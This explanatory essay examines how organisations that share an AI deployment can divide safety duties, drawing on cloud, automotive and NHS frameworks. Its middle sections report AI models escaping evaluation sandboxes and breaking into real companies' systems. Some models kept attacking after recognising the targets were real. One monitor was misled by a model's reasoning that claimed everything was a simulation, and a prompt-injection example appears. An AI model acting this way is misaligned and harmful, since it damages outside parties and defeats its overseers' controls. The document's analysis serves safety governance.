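# Assigning One Safety Authority Across Organisations That Share an AI Deployment

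## Who does what in a shared AI deployment

An AI deployment is the use of an AI system in real work, such as sorting a hospital's post or answering a bank's customers. The organisation that uses the system has often built little of it. One company trains the underlying model, another adapts it, another supplies the computers, and outside firms may test the result. Safety authority over a deployment is the power to set safety requirements for the shared system, check that everyone meets them, and stop work that breaches them. Other industries had to coordinate safety across organisations long before AI did. On a chemical or nuclear site, dozens of contractors may work around the same plant, and a mistake by one can injure another's employees.

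Who does what depends largely on the difference between a model and a system. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. A system is the model and everything around it, including the software that feeds it documents, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the logs, and the people who read the results. A hospital can run a system for years without having a copy of the model.

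Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe the usual chain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. A developer trains the model, and one or more firms adapt it for a particular use, typically on a cloud provider's computers. A professional user, such as a bank, then uses the system, and the recipient feels the effects without having had any part in producing them. The names for these roles vary, and "deployer" causes the most trouble because in EU law it means the organisation that uses the system, while Reed and colleagues use it for the firms between the developer and the professional user. "Operator" is a safer word for the organisation that uses the system in its own work.

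### A hospital that ranks its referrals

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to read referral letters from family doctors and rank them by urgency, to help decide which patients to see first. Company A built the model. Company B fine-tuned it, meaning that B trained the finished model further on clinical records so that it would read medical letters better. Company C hosts it, the hospital operates it, and Company E, an outside evaluator, monitors its output.

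Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, used to receive referrals by fax and process them by hand. It has since developed a tool that flags the urgent ones. *Mayo Clinic triages patient referrals with AI*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes an operations manager on the value of letting staff check the referral summaries for accuracy.

Sometimes one organisation holds all the main roles. The Southern California Permanente Medical Group found no suitable product on the market, so its physicians built their own tool to move urgent patient messages to the top of the inbox. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *22 hours to 5*, the median response time for urgent messages fell from 22 hours to five. In a study of more than three million messages, the tool was 81% accurate, nearly double the older system's accuracy, but it still misclassified roughly one message in five. The group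 watches for drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change) and recalibrates the tool when needed. The people who notice a fault and the people who can repair it have the same employer, unlike in the example with A, B, C and E.

### Which controls each organisation can reach

Company A applies most of its controls before anyone else uses the model. A chooses the training data, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, tests it, and documents the weaknesses it finds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists data curation and adversarial training (practice against hostile prompts) among the safeguards at this stage, and describes both as useful but imperfect. For a referral tool, the documentation probably matters most, because B and the hospital need to know about any weakness A has found, such as poor handling of long documents.

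B can change the weights themselves, and can do damage unintentionally. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. Once B has fine-tuned the model, the hospital is using a different version from the one A tested. B is best placed to test it again because B knows what it changed.

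C works outside the model. It can filter inputs and outputs, limit which outside addresses the system may contact, restrict who may connect, keep logs, and switch the whole system off. These controls can survive fine-tuning that strips out restraints inside the model, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrain a model while it runs. Ansari found the technical basis for fifteen of the twenty already in commercial use. But C's controls work only if C is willing to run them. Filters also use computing power, and some attacks get past them.

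The hospital decides which letters go into the system and what staff do with the ranking. Having a nurse read every letter the assistant ranks at the bottom is a safety control, and so is a rule that sends any letter mentioning chest pain straight to a doctor. But human review can become less effective over time. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people will stop using their own judgement and approve whatever the system recommends, and they leave it to the organisation to counter this with training and procedures.

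E can do little more than watch. If E finds cardiac letters slipping down the list, the cause might be B's latest fine-tuning, a change to the hospital's referral form, or a decision by C to run a compressed copy of the model, which uses lower-precision numbers to save money but is somewhat less accurate. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that such uncertainty about the cause is normal in these systems, because each organisation generally sees and controls only the parts it manages. They imagine an employee telling a workplace support chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a bought-in service classes the case as a mental health crisis, and a model from another source writes a response to the crisis. The employee ends up with a formal report on file. Neumann and Singh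 point out that an audit of the final output might catch the overreaction without revealing which combination of parts produced it.

Being a public body does not give an evaluator the power to intervene either. Hilbert (2026) notes in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute both test models for their governments, but neither can attach conditions to a deployment or order a recall.

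### Two versions of the example

How much A can do after release depends on how A released the model.

In the open-weight version, A publishes the weights for anyone to download. B downloads and fine-tunes them, then gives the result to C, which runs it on its own computers. A hospital might well prefer this, since patient records can stay on premises it has chosen. In the paid-access version, A keeps the weights and runs the model itself. B fine-tunes through a service that A sells, and C hosts only the hospital's referral software, which sends each letter to A and receives a score.

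*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts its own model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these things for a copy that somebody has downloaded. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that, after releasing these two open-weight models, it could neither add protections against a determined attacker nor revoke access. It added that in some settings businesses would have to build extra safeguards to match those in OpenAI's hosted products.

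The loss also matters for the hospital's assistant, even though nobody is attacking it. Suppose A discovers that its model confuses months with years in small children's ages. In the paid-access version, A can repair the model for every customer, but in the open-weight version it can only publish a corrected model, which B must fine-tune again before C installs the result. Tse and colleagues stress that downstream firms adopt such updates voluntarily, if at all.

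A keeps one means of control over an open-weight model, a licence that can forbid certain uses, but it is weak. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) mentions the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used in military applications that Meta's licence expressly prohibited.

Even in the paid-access version, A does not have full control. It can read the letters that reach it, if privacy law and its contract allow, but it cannot see what the hospital does with the scores. Tse and colleagues make the same point about providers of closed models in general, and add that fine-tuning services can override a model's guardrails even when the provider hosts the model. A's control over the model can also harm the hospital as well as help it, since an update that improves the model for most customers could reorder the referral list overnight.

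| Organisation | Open-weight version | Paid-access version |
|---|---|---|
| A, model builder | Sees nothing of the hospital's use. Changes only future releases. Cannot stop C's copy. | Sees letters and scores, within legal limits. Changes the model, its filters and its usage limits. Can cut off access. |
| B, fine-tuner | Sees its own training records and tests. Changes the weights by supplying a new version. Cannot stop C's copy. | Sees its own training records and tests. Changes the model only as far as A's service allows. Cannot stop A's service. |
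| C, host | Sees all traffic. Changes filters, network limits, logs and the version in use. Can shut the model down. | Sees traffic through the referral software. Changes the controls around that software. Can cut the link to A. |
| Hospital, operator | Sees letters, rankings and what becomes of patients. Changes staff review. Can stop using the ranking. | The same. |
| E, evaluator | Sees the output it receives. Changes nothing and stops nothing. | The same. |

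Contracts can narrow or widen these powers. For example, the hospital might forbid A to store letters, or require C to switch the assistant off within an hour of a request from E.

### Responsibility, authority, accountability and liability

In a shared deployment, these four words can refer to four different organisations, although people use them almost interchangeably in everyday speech and in much writing on AI.

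Suppose the clinical records B used for training rarely contained SOB, doctors' abbreviation for shortness of breath, so the assistant ranks letters containing it too low. A patient waits six weeks and comes to harm. Responsibility is a duty to do something, and B had it if B had agreed to test the model on a sample of the hospital's own letters. Authority is the power to make something happen. C had the authority to go back to an earlier version of the model, and the hospital had the authority to tell staff to ignore the ranking. Accountability means having to answer for the outcome. The patient's family and the health regulator will probably turn to the hospital's medical director, who may never have heard of B's training records. Liability means having to pay, and a court might place it on the hospital, B, A, or several of them together.

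The four can be split between organisations in less dramatic ways. E has a responsibility to report a drop in accuracy but no authority to halt the system, while C has that authority but, under many hosting contracts, may have no responsibility to look at medical quality.

Reed and colleagues explain why the mismatch bothers lawyers. Regulation is ordinarily based on the assumption that whoever carries out an activity understands and controls its risks, so responsibility can follow control. In an AI supply chain, that knowledge is scattered. Developers know their models' failings but cannot know every use, and users who understand their own use may know nothing of those failings. Firms may withhold what they know for commercial reasons, and some risks appear only when different firms' components are combined. Reed and colleagues would leave primary responsibility with the regulated user,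 here the hospital, and have regulators take more account of what the other firms contributed, knew and could have prevented.

Hilbert is more optimistic about tracing who did what. He argues that every layer of an AI system records a human choice, from the goal the developer set in training to the instructions the user typed. He concludes that a court can trace these choices, grade each party's responsibility by how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the harm was, and divide liability accordingly. "Responsibility" here means something close to a share of the blame, rather than a duty accepted beforehand. Both accounts could be right, because they deal with different moments. A court with years to gather evidence may be able to reconstruct B's choice of training records, but that doesn't help the nurse decide whether to trust the list while using it.

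Legislation does not automatically bring the four together. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) examine how the EU's AI Act divides obligations among model providers, system providers and those who use the systems. They argue that with AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, the gaps in what each party knows widen, and that duties to disclose information do not fix the fragmentation. The hospital's assistant is a simpler case because it only ranks letters. It would be closer to an AI agent if the hospital also let it book the appointments.

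### Three possible arrangements

The five organisations can settle these matters in advance by dividing the duties in writing, with each remaining in charge of its own part. They could agree, for instance, that B tests each new version on the hospital's letters, C keeps the logs for a year, and the hospital reviews the lowest-ranked letters every day.

They can instead accept one organisation as the controlling party, with safety authority over all the others for this system. The hospital is an obvious candidate, though C or A could take the role in some deployments. The controlling party sets the requirements, checks the others' work, and can order a stop even when the fault is in a part it does not run.

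The organisations can also have no arrangement, in which case each follows its own policies and the law. C may still run a filter and the hospital may still have a nurse reading letters, but they have not agreed who tests what, or whom E should ring when the cardiac letters start to get worse.

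## How a safety task falls between two organisations

Suppose B delivers a new version of the hospital's assistant, and nobody tests it on the hospital's own letters before the nurses start using it. There may have been a gap, meaning the test was nobody's duty. Or there may have been a false assumption, meaning B believed the hospital would run the test and the hospital believed B already had. In the second case, both organisations count the test as done.

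In an overlap, two organisations control the same thing and their controls conflict. If the assistant ranks letters containing SOB too low, B might raise the score of every such letter on the same morning that C restores an older version without the fault. Either fix would work alone, but together they rank breathless patients above people who need a doctor sooner.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, gives a general account of such failures in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats safety as a problem of control. Whoever keeps a process within safe limits needs a goal, a way to act on the process, an accurate picture of its current state, and feedback to keep that picture up to date. Following the French psychologist Jacques Leplat, she expects trouble in boundary areas and overlap areas. In a boundary area, controllers manage adjoining processes,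 and an action gets missed because duties along the edge are often vague. In an overlap area, two controllers influence the same process and can work against each other. In her terms, a false assumption is one controller's mistaken picture of the other's part that no feedback has corrected.

Both kinds of error have caused plane crashes. In 2002, two planes were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller ordered one crew to descend while their collision-avoidance device signalled a climb, and they obeyed the controller. The other crew was also descending, following its own device, and the collision killed 71 people. Leveson's example of a false assumption is the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore. The pilot switched off his flight director, a display that guides steering, and assumed that the copilot would do the same. If both had been off, the automatic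 throttle would have held the plane's speed on the approach. The copilot's was still on, which contributed to the crash short of the runway.

Organisations can find a gap by comparing their lists of duties, since the task is on nobody's list. The comparison may not reveal a false assumption that the other organisation has done the task. A hospital asked whether anyone tested the new version, for example, will answer in good faith that organisation B did.

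### The tests that Irregular ran for Anthropic

Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, uses outside companies to help measure how well each new model can attack computer systems, so that it can choose suitable safeguards before release. One of these companies, the security firm Irregular, builds simulated networks for the tests. The test is usually a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a machine on the network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Because Anthropic wants to know the model's full capabilities, the model runs without the filters and monitoring used in released products. The safety of the exercise therefore depends heavily on the network being closed.

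On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On 23 July Anthropic began searching its own records and stopped all its cyber evaluations. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, it reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. It had identified all three by 24 July, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

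In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target whose name matched the web domain of a real company. The model entered the real company's systems and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, and carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used what it gained from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

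Anthropic supplied the prompt, which told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's environment did have internet access. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew of it until the July review. Neither company's published accounts explain what each side had understood. Nobody properly checked before the runs began whether the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic lists that check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It adds that live monitoring would have helped and that both companies could have read the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

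The false assumption about the open network was much like the one about the untested hospital letters. Anthropic wrote a sentence about the state of a network that another company had configured, and it had no feedback that could have shown the sentence was wrong. Anthropic later admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, which Irregular controlled.

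Log review looks more like a gap, although the public evidence doesn't settle it. In August, Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected the network logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. In a follow-up letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic's reply had not addressed the question. Anthropic had already partly answered it in its August post. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The lack of full review reflects a second false assumption if Irregular believed that Anthropic was reading everything, or a gap if neither company had considered who should read the logs.

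The task of setting limits on the exercise also fell between the two organisations. Irregular says the instructions in the name-collision test gave the model the target's name and internal addresses. Anthropic says its prompts set no limits on where the model could look. Both accounts can be true, since telling a model where a target is does not forbid it to look elsewhere.

### Irregular's account and its other clients

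Irregular published *Addressing Recent Incidents* after its clients had made their own disclosures. The company says it left internet access available unintentionally. It normally checks that a fictional company name does not belong to a real business, and it blames human oversight for missing this one, adding that the real domain was not widely known. It says a round of testing involves at least thousands of simulations, typically within 48 to 72 hours, and that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It adds that because the model is supposed to hack during these tests, ordinary monitoring software flags most of its intended behaviour.

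Security specialists criticised Irregular's post. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who found that the post gave three incompatible explanations of the name collision: a failed process, an unavoidable limitation, and a domain that became relevant only later. Irregular proposes to recheck its scenarios before each run, which in Woodward's view would directly address only the last explanation. That seems too strict, since rechecking also gives another chance to catch a name that was missed the first time. His complaint that Irregular did not say who was responsible for its corrective measures is harder to answer.

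Irregular also says that all the public disclosures concern one underlying issue, which originated in a single scenario. That may be true of the name collision, which several clients encountered, but it conflicts with Anthropic's account that each of the three incidents came from a different scenario.

The clients included most of Anthropic's main competitors. Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular evaluation, and The Record reports that Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, blamed some form of misconfigured test environment. Willison (2026), a programmer who collects such cases on his weblog, quotes OpenAI's statement that a fictional target's name had matched a real domain and that its model had exploited the real website. Google's case came out later. Its Gemini model had entered the protected systems of three companies in May, during a test that Irregular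 ran. In a report that Willison quotes, Google said that the model ended each intrusion after determining that the company was real.

Irregular was the only organisation that took part in all these tests. An open connection in one client's runs was a sign that other clients' runs might have one too, but clients could not see their competitors' transcripts. Irregular now wants clearer ways for organisations to share information. It also plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions and agree them with the client, which would directly address false assumptions.

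### The conditions Anthropic set for its partners

Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It linked this to blameless post-mortems, in which engineers look for what to repair without assigning fault. It did not say that it was solely responsible, and it described failures on both sides, so it took on the duty to repair things without conceding liability.

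Anthropic could act on that statement because an evaluator needs the builder's permission to test an unreleased model. It paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, then resumed them under practices that it published on 31 August. These practices apply to every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards.

The test must run by default in a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection is to the model. Before a run, the evaluator should have the model try to escape the sandbox, under close human supervision and without internet access, and should confirm that the challenge has a solution. Models that cannot reach their target often look for another way to finish, as happened in two of the incidents. During the run, a monitor given the limits of the exercise should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic.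 If the model crosses a limit, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

Every prompt must also specify which targets and actions are in scope, and must express the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). Anthropic's claim was true only if Irregular had configured the network correctly, so a configuration mistake at Irregular made Anthropic's prompt misleading. An instruction still applies when the network is open by accident.

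One remaining weakness is that Anthropic wants the network's isolation verified before every evaluation but does not say who should verify it. Perhaps it means the partner, which it also makes responsible for the escape test and the check for a solution. Given how the incidents arose, naming a person at each company would be safer.

### How far the models themselves were to blame

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the model's own conduct. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos took a similar view the day after the disclosure. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he drew the same lesson he had drawn from OpenAI's case, which he had described as mainly about containment, where long-established security practice still decides the outcome.

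Anthropic revised its diagnosis on 9 September. While assembling transcripts for an outside investigator, it had found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That brought the total to seven runs and moved the earliest case back by three months. Anthropic now attributed the models' behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when it could cause harm. It conceded that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

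The evidence against Mythos 5 is the most detailed. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model, one at a time, the responses it had received from the systems it was exploring. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the copies judged the responses to come from real systems 79% of the time, whereas during the incident the model had recognised them as real in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the run from various points with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. So the false statement in the prompt does not fully explain what the model did.

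In another test, in July, the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet and that Anthropic has called its behaviour severe. Because the institute had granted the access deliberately, a misconfigured network could not have been the cause.

Other results weaken the case for treating the models' conduct as the main cause of the Irregular incidents. Anthropic still believes that none of the four would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. For good conduct to have prevented them, the models would have had to stop earlier than any model did in the disclosed runs. Gemini and Anthropic's research model both ended their intrusions only after they were inside. When Anthropic replayed its research model's run, the model kept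 attacking in most of the replays, which suggests that the original stop was partly luck.

Anthropic says its testing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, although its earlier documents had described milder forms of both behaviours. Builders commission these tests because they do not yet know what a model will do, so a test environment that is safe only when the model behaves well is inadequate. The models' conduct explains much of the damage, especially in the Mythos 5 run, but the open network better explains why a supposedly sealed exercise reached outsiders at all.

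The conduct finding adds work for each party. Only Anthropic can retrain the model. Newer models appear to do better. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being evaluated, which makes the improvement harder to trust.

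Evaluators have to be careful about what they give their monitors. noze reports that one of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning and about 50% when it didn't. The reasoning contained repeated claims that everything was a simulation, and the monitor accepted them. The August practices ask partners to monitor the model's thinking along with its actions, so a partner that gives both to one monitor could reproduce this weakness. Anthropic says that its newer live monitors catch the behaviour reliably.

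METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating all four incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff, under an initial eight-week agreement that can be extended. On 5 November it published a report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that this report is separate from the investigation. METR appears to have published no findings from the investigation by that date, so the analysis of the models' conduct still comes mainly from Anthropic. The company has released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to examine. Its September conclusions were less flattering to its models than its July ones, which makes the later conclusions somewhat more credible.

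### Whether one named authority would have prevented the incidents

A single safety authority would probably have prevented the four Anthropic incidents if it had tested the network, or demanded proof of a test, before letting a run start. Naming an authority without that duty would have changed little. If the companies had put Anthropic in charge, Anthropic would still have believed that the network was closed, and Irregular might have checked less carefully because it trusted Anthropic to check.

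Some evidence suggests that sharing was part of the problem. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including those from many of its internal tests and training runs, and found no other case of similar severity. All four incidents had occurred in environments built by one outside evaluator, Irregular. But because only one evaluator was involved, the fault may lie more with Irregular's practices than with divided control. Anthropic also found misconfigured sandboxes in its own internal tests, which models had used without compromising any outside systems. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from a test that OpenAI ran itself.

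A named authority would have had a clearer effect on detection. The January incident came to light in August. Someone with a duty to read the logs could have found it much sooner, and perhaps prevented later incidents. That person would also have needed better tools, because few runs went wrong and every log looked suspicious.

The January run also shows that someone needs to be available to receive a request to stop. The model had accidentally made its own task impossible. It tried eight times to exit, failed, and then looked for other ways to finish, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. A live monitor with a person responding to it could have ended the exercise at the first attempt to exit.

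It is less obvious who should hold the authority. Anthropic could withhold its model, and on 23 July it stopped its own tests at once, but it had no say over the tests that Irregular ran for Meta, OpenAI and Google. Irregular controlled the network and worked with all four builders, but its own checks had failed. If each builder became the controlling party for its own tests, Irregular would have four sets of rules to follow, and the builders' authority would overlap in a shared environment. Their rules could conflict, because builders may differ over internet access, which Irregular considers essential to some realistic tests and Anthropic now excludes by default.

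Duplicate checks carry no such risk. If Anthropic and Irregular both test the connection before a run, they waste a little time, but neither has to rely on the other having done it. Conflicting orders cause more trouble, because if one client wants a connection open and another wants it shut on the same network, somebody has to decide between them.

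## Dividing safety duties by agreement

Irregular plans to agree each test's assumptions with the client, a small example of organisations dividing safety duties in writing without one being in charge of the others.

### The cloud industry's division of duties

Cloud providers divide security duties with their customers under a shared-responsibility model, and the division depends on how much the customer rents. A customer that rents bare machines (infrastructure as a service) looks after the operating system and everything that runs on it, while the provider looks after the building, the hardware and the network. A customer that rents a finished application (software as a service) leaves most of this to the provider, but still decides who may log in and what data to enter. Platform as a service, in which the customer builds an application from the provider's ready-made parts, falls in between.

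ShanShan Pa, a compliance specialist writing for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, applies the model to AI with a car analogy. The AI model's builder is like a manufacturer, which must make the engine safe and supply an owner's manual. The platform that sells access to the AI model is like a dealership, which must follow the manufacturer's terms and pass them on to its customers. The user is like a driver and is responsible for the driving, which includes checking the AI model's output. The analogy fits a hospital that gives its assistant documents B never meant it to read. It fits less well when the assistant ranks letters containing SOB too low, because the nurse cannot see the fault on the screen.

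### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group within the standards body OASIS Open, approved a much more detailed version in May 2026. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers. The business and usage layer covers policies, staff training and sector rules. The information layer covers data and access to it. The application layer is the software around the model, the platform layer is the computers and services that run the model, and the model provider layer covers training and training data. Older cloud frameworks had three layers, to which CoSAI added one for sector regulation and one for the supply of models.

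CoSAI also defines eight roles:

- model provider
- data provider
- application developer
- provider of agent platforms and frameworks
- AI platform provider, which supplies the computers and basic services
- model-serving provider, which runs the model on them
- system governance, meaning the people who set and enforce the rules
- system users

One organisation can hold several roles. C would be both platform provider and model-serving provider, and the hospital would supply the governance staff, the users and the letters. None of the eight roles covers an outside evaluator, so E has no obvious place. The nearest fit is to treat E as working for the hospital's governance staff.

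CoSAI assigns tasks by breaking a layer into components and marking each party as accountable, responsible, supporting or not involved in each one. The responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for it. In staff training, for example, the operator is accountable, the application developer is responsible and the other parties support them. CoSAI's main rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party.

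CoSAI illustrates the rule with a prompt injection, an attack that uses instructions in the model's input to override its intended behaviour. In the example, the attack gets past a customer chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data. The model provider is accountable for the model's weakness to such attacks and for documenting it. The platform provider is accountable for isolating customers' systems from each other. The application developer is accountable for the filters and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The operator is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach, and having an incident plan. CoSAI wants the parties to identify the controls that failed and who must repair them, rather than argue about fault.

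The rule is harder to apply to B's work. CoSAI's table makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning and the application developer responsible for it. But in the open-weight version of the hospital example, A may not know that B exists, so it can hardly be held accountable for B's training. CoSAI's definition of a model provider also includes firms that significantly modify a model for distribution, which would make B accountable. That is a better result, but A and B then share a role that has only one column in the table. For highly autonomous agents, CoSAI drops the rule and has the agent provider share accountability with the application developer.

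CoSAI asks for evidence that each party has done its part, such as test reports, security audits and model cards (documents describing a model's abilities and limits). It sets no penalties itself, leaving the consequences of failure to regulation and to contracts, which may include indemnities (promises by one party to cover another's losses).

### Development interface agreements for cars

Carmakers have a stricter version. A driver-assistance feature may combine a camera, a radar, a processing unit, the brakes and the engine, with parts from different suppliers. ISO 26262 covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems in production vehicles. Its eighth part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), requires the customer and its suppliers to comply with the standard jointly, agree their responsibilities for every phase from concept to decommissioning, and record them in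 a development interface agreement. The same requirements apply between a supplier and its subcontractors, and so on down the chain.

According to slides by Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, the agreement must contain:

- the name of a safety manager on each side
- how the two sides will adapt the standard's sequence of safety work to the project
- the activities that the customer will carry out and those that the supplier will carry out
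- the documents and other information that they will exchange
- the departments or people responsible for each activity
- the safety targets, including the risk class, which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding
- the supporting processes and tools, and how the two sides' tools will work together

*Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management* (Frese, Hatebur and colleagues, 2018) describes how agreements at Ford cover individual documents. The carmaker and supplier settle who writes each document, when it is due, whether the reader gets a full or shortened version, and whether the reader will spot-check it, review it fully or approve it. A supplier can also let the carmaker read a document on the supplier's premises without handing over a copy. That would suit AI companies that withhold test results for commercial reasons, since B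 could read A's findings about long documents without receiving a copy.

ISO exempts some ready-made parts from these requirements, including parts designed for general use on the basis of assumptions about the vehicle. Someone must then check those assumptions against the actual vehicle. A general-purpose model is similar. Organisation A trained it without knowing it would be used for referral letters, so whoever puts it into a referral tool needs to check whether A's assumptions hold there.

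ISO does not prescribe how to divide the technical work. Slides published by Automotive SPIN (2021), an Italian network for car software, note that a carmaker could even assign the hazard analysis to a supplier. The slides say this freedom follows almost naturally, because safety emerges from the whole system and no standard could divide it up in advance.

The carmaker keeps more power than the word "agreement" suggests. In the projects that Frese and colleagues describe, the carmaker is responsible for the overall system and sends a team to assess each supplier's work. The team recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection.

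### Two safety cases for one hospital system

The NHS in England divides safety duties between manufacturer and operator through two standards, which it introduced in 2009 and last updated in 2018. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys and uses it. Both organisations must name a clinical safety officer, who must be a senior clinician with current professional registration, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*. Each also keeps its own safety case, a documented, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

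The operator's safety case draws on the manufacturer's. According to *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, an NHS guide for healthcare organisations, the operator has a right to the manufacturer's safety case report, which lists the risks the manufacturer found, the controls it built in, and any controls it has transferred to the operator. The operator must put the transferred controls into practice and look for other risks itself. In the hospital example, B might report that the assistant handles handwritten letters badly and transfer a control requiring staff to read those letters themselves. The hospital's officer would then have to make sure they do, and would also look for local problems, such as a clinic that uses an unusual abbreviation.

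Transferred controls require the maker to state in writing what it expects the operator to do, and the operator can check whether it is complying. If Irregular had transferred the task of checking the network to Anthropic in this way, Anthropic would at least have known about it.

The pair covers only part of the chain, however. In the hospital example, B is the most likely manufacturer. A makes a general model and C rents out computers. Neither is clearly a maker of health IT, so B's safety case or the hospital's would have to cover their work.

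NHS England held 11 focus groups on the standards between January and July 2025, with manufacturers, care providers and clinical safety officers. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that every group wanted clinical risk management to stay mandatory, and that the groups found no existing standard that could replace these two. The groups also found that the standards did not cover AI governance, interactions between complex systems or cooperation across organisations, and thought compliance checks were too weak. Health and care bodies currently need only "have regard to" the standards. New legal powers would let a revised version require compliance, including from IT suppliers.

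Two officers can also duplicate work or do it badly. The consultancy 8fold Governance says some officers spend too much effort on low-risk products and give high-risk ones a cursory check, while others try to review the manufacturer's entire technical file. 8fold thinks a full review may suit the manufacturer's officer but not the operator's.

### A table for the hospital

The five organisations in the open-weight version could combine these approaches in one table, with each row listing one accountable party and a document proving that the work was done.

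| Duty | Accountable | Help from others | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the base model's known weaknesses and any corrections | A | B reads them before training | Model card |
| Test each new fine-tuned version on the hospital's letters | B | Hospital supplies letters and doctors' own rankings | Signed test report |
| Tell the hospital which controls its staff must run | B | Hospital's safety officer questions B's | Safety case report |
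| Install a new version only after B's test, and keep the old one ready | C | B sends the report | Installation record |
| Keep logs for a year | C | None | Monthly check that the logs are complete |
| Read the logs and compare rankings with doctors' later decisions | E | C supplies logs, hospital supplies decisions | Monthly report |
| Read the lowest-ranked letters every day | Hospital | None | Daily sheet signed by a nurse |
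| Decide what to do when E reports a problem | Hospital | C switches the assistant off on request | Incident record |

An empty cell would reveal a gap, such as nobody reading the logs. The last column helps prevent false assumptions. For example, a hospital without a signed report for the new version knows it cannot rely on B's test.

A's row is weaker than the others because A published its model under a licence and has signed nothing with the hospital, so that row records only what everyone hopes A will do. In the paid-access version, A would have a contract with B, and B could try to negotiate the duty into it.

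### A change that no row foresaw

Suppose C switches to faster inference software, the program that loads the weights and calculates the model's answers. The weights are the same, but the new program rounds some intermediate results differently, which moves scores by about 0.01. The hospital aims to see patients within two weeks if their letters score 0.80 or more. If it receives 200 letters a day and 2% of them drop from just above 0.80 to just below it, four patients a day join the slower queue, or 80 over four working weeks.

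Nobody has broken the agreement. B must test each new fine-tuned version, and there isn't one. C must wait for B's report before installing a new version, but C takes "version" to mean the weights. The nurse reads the lowest-ranked letters, but the affected ones are in the middle of the list. E might notice the problem in its monthly report, but the average accuracy may look the same if about as many letters move up as down.

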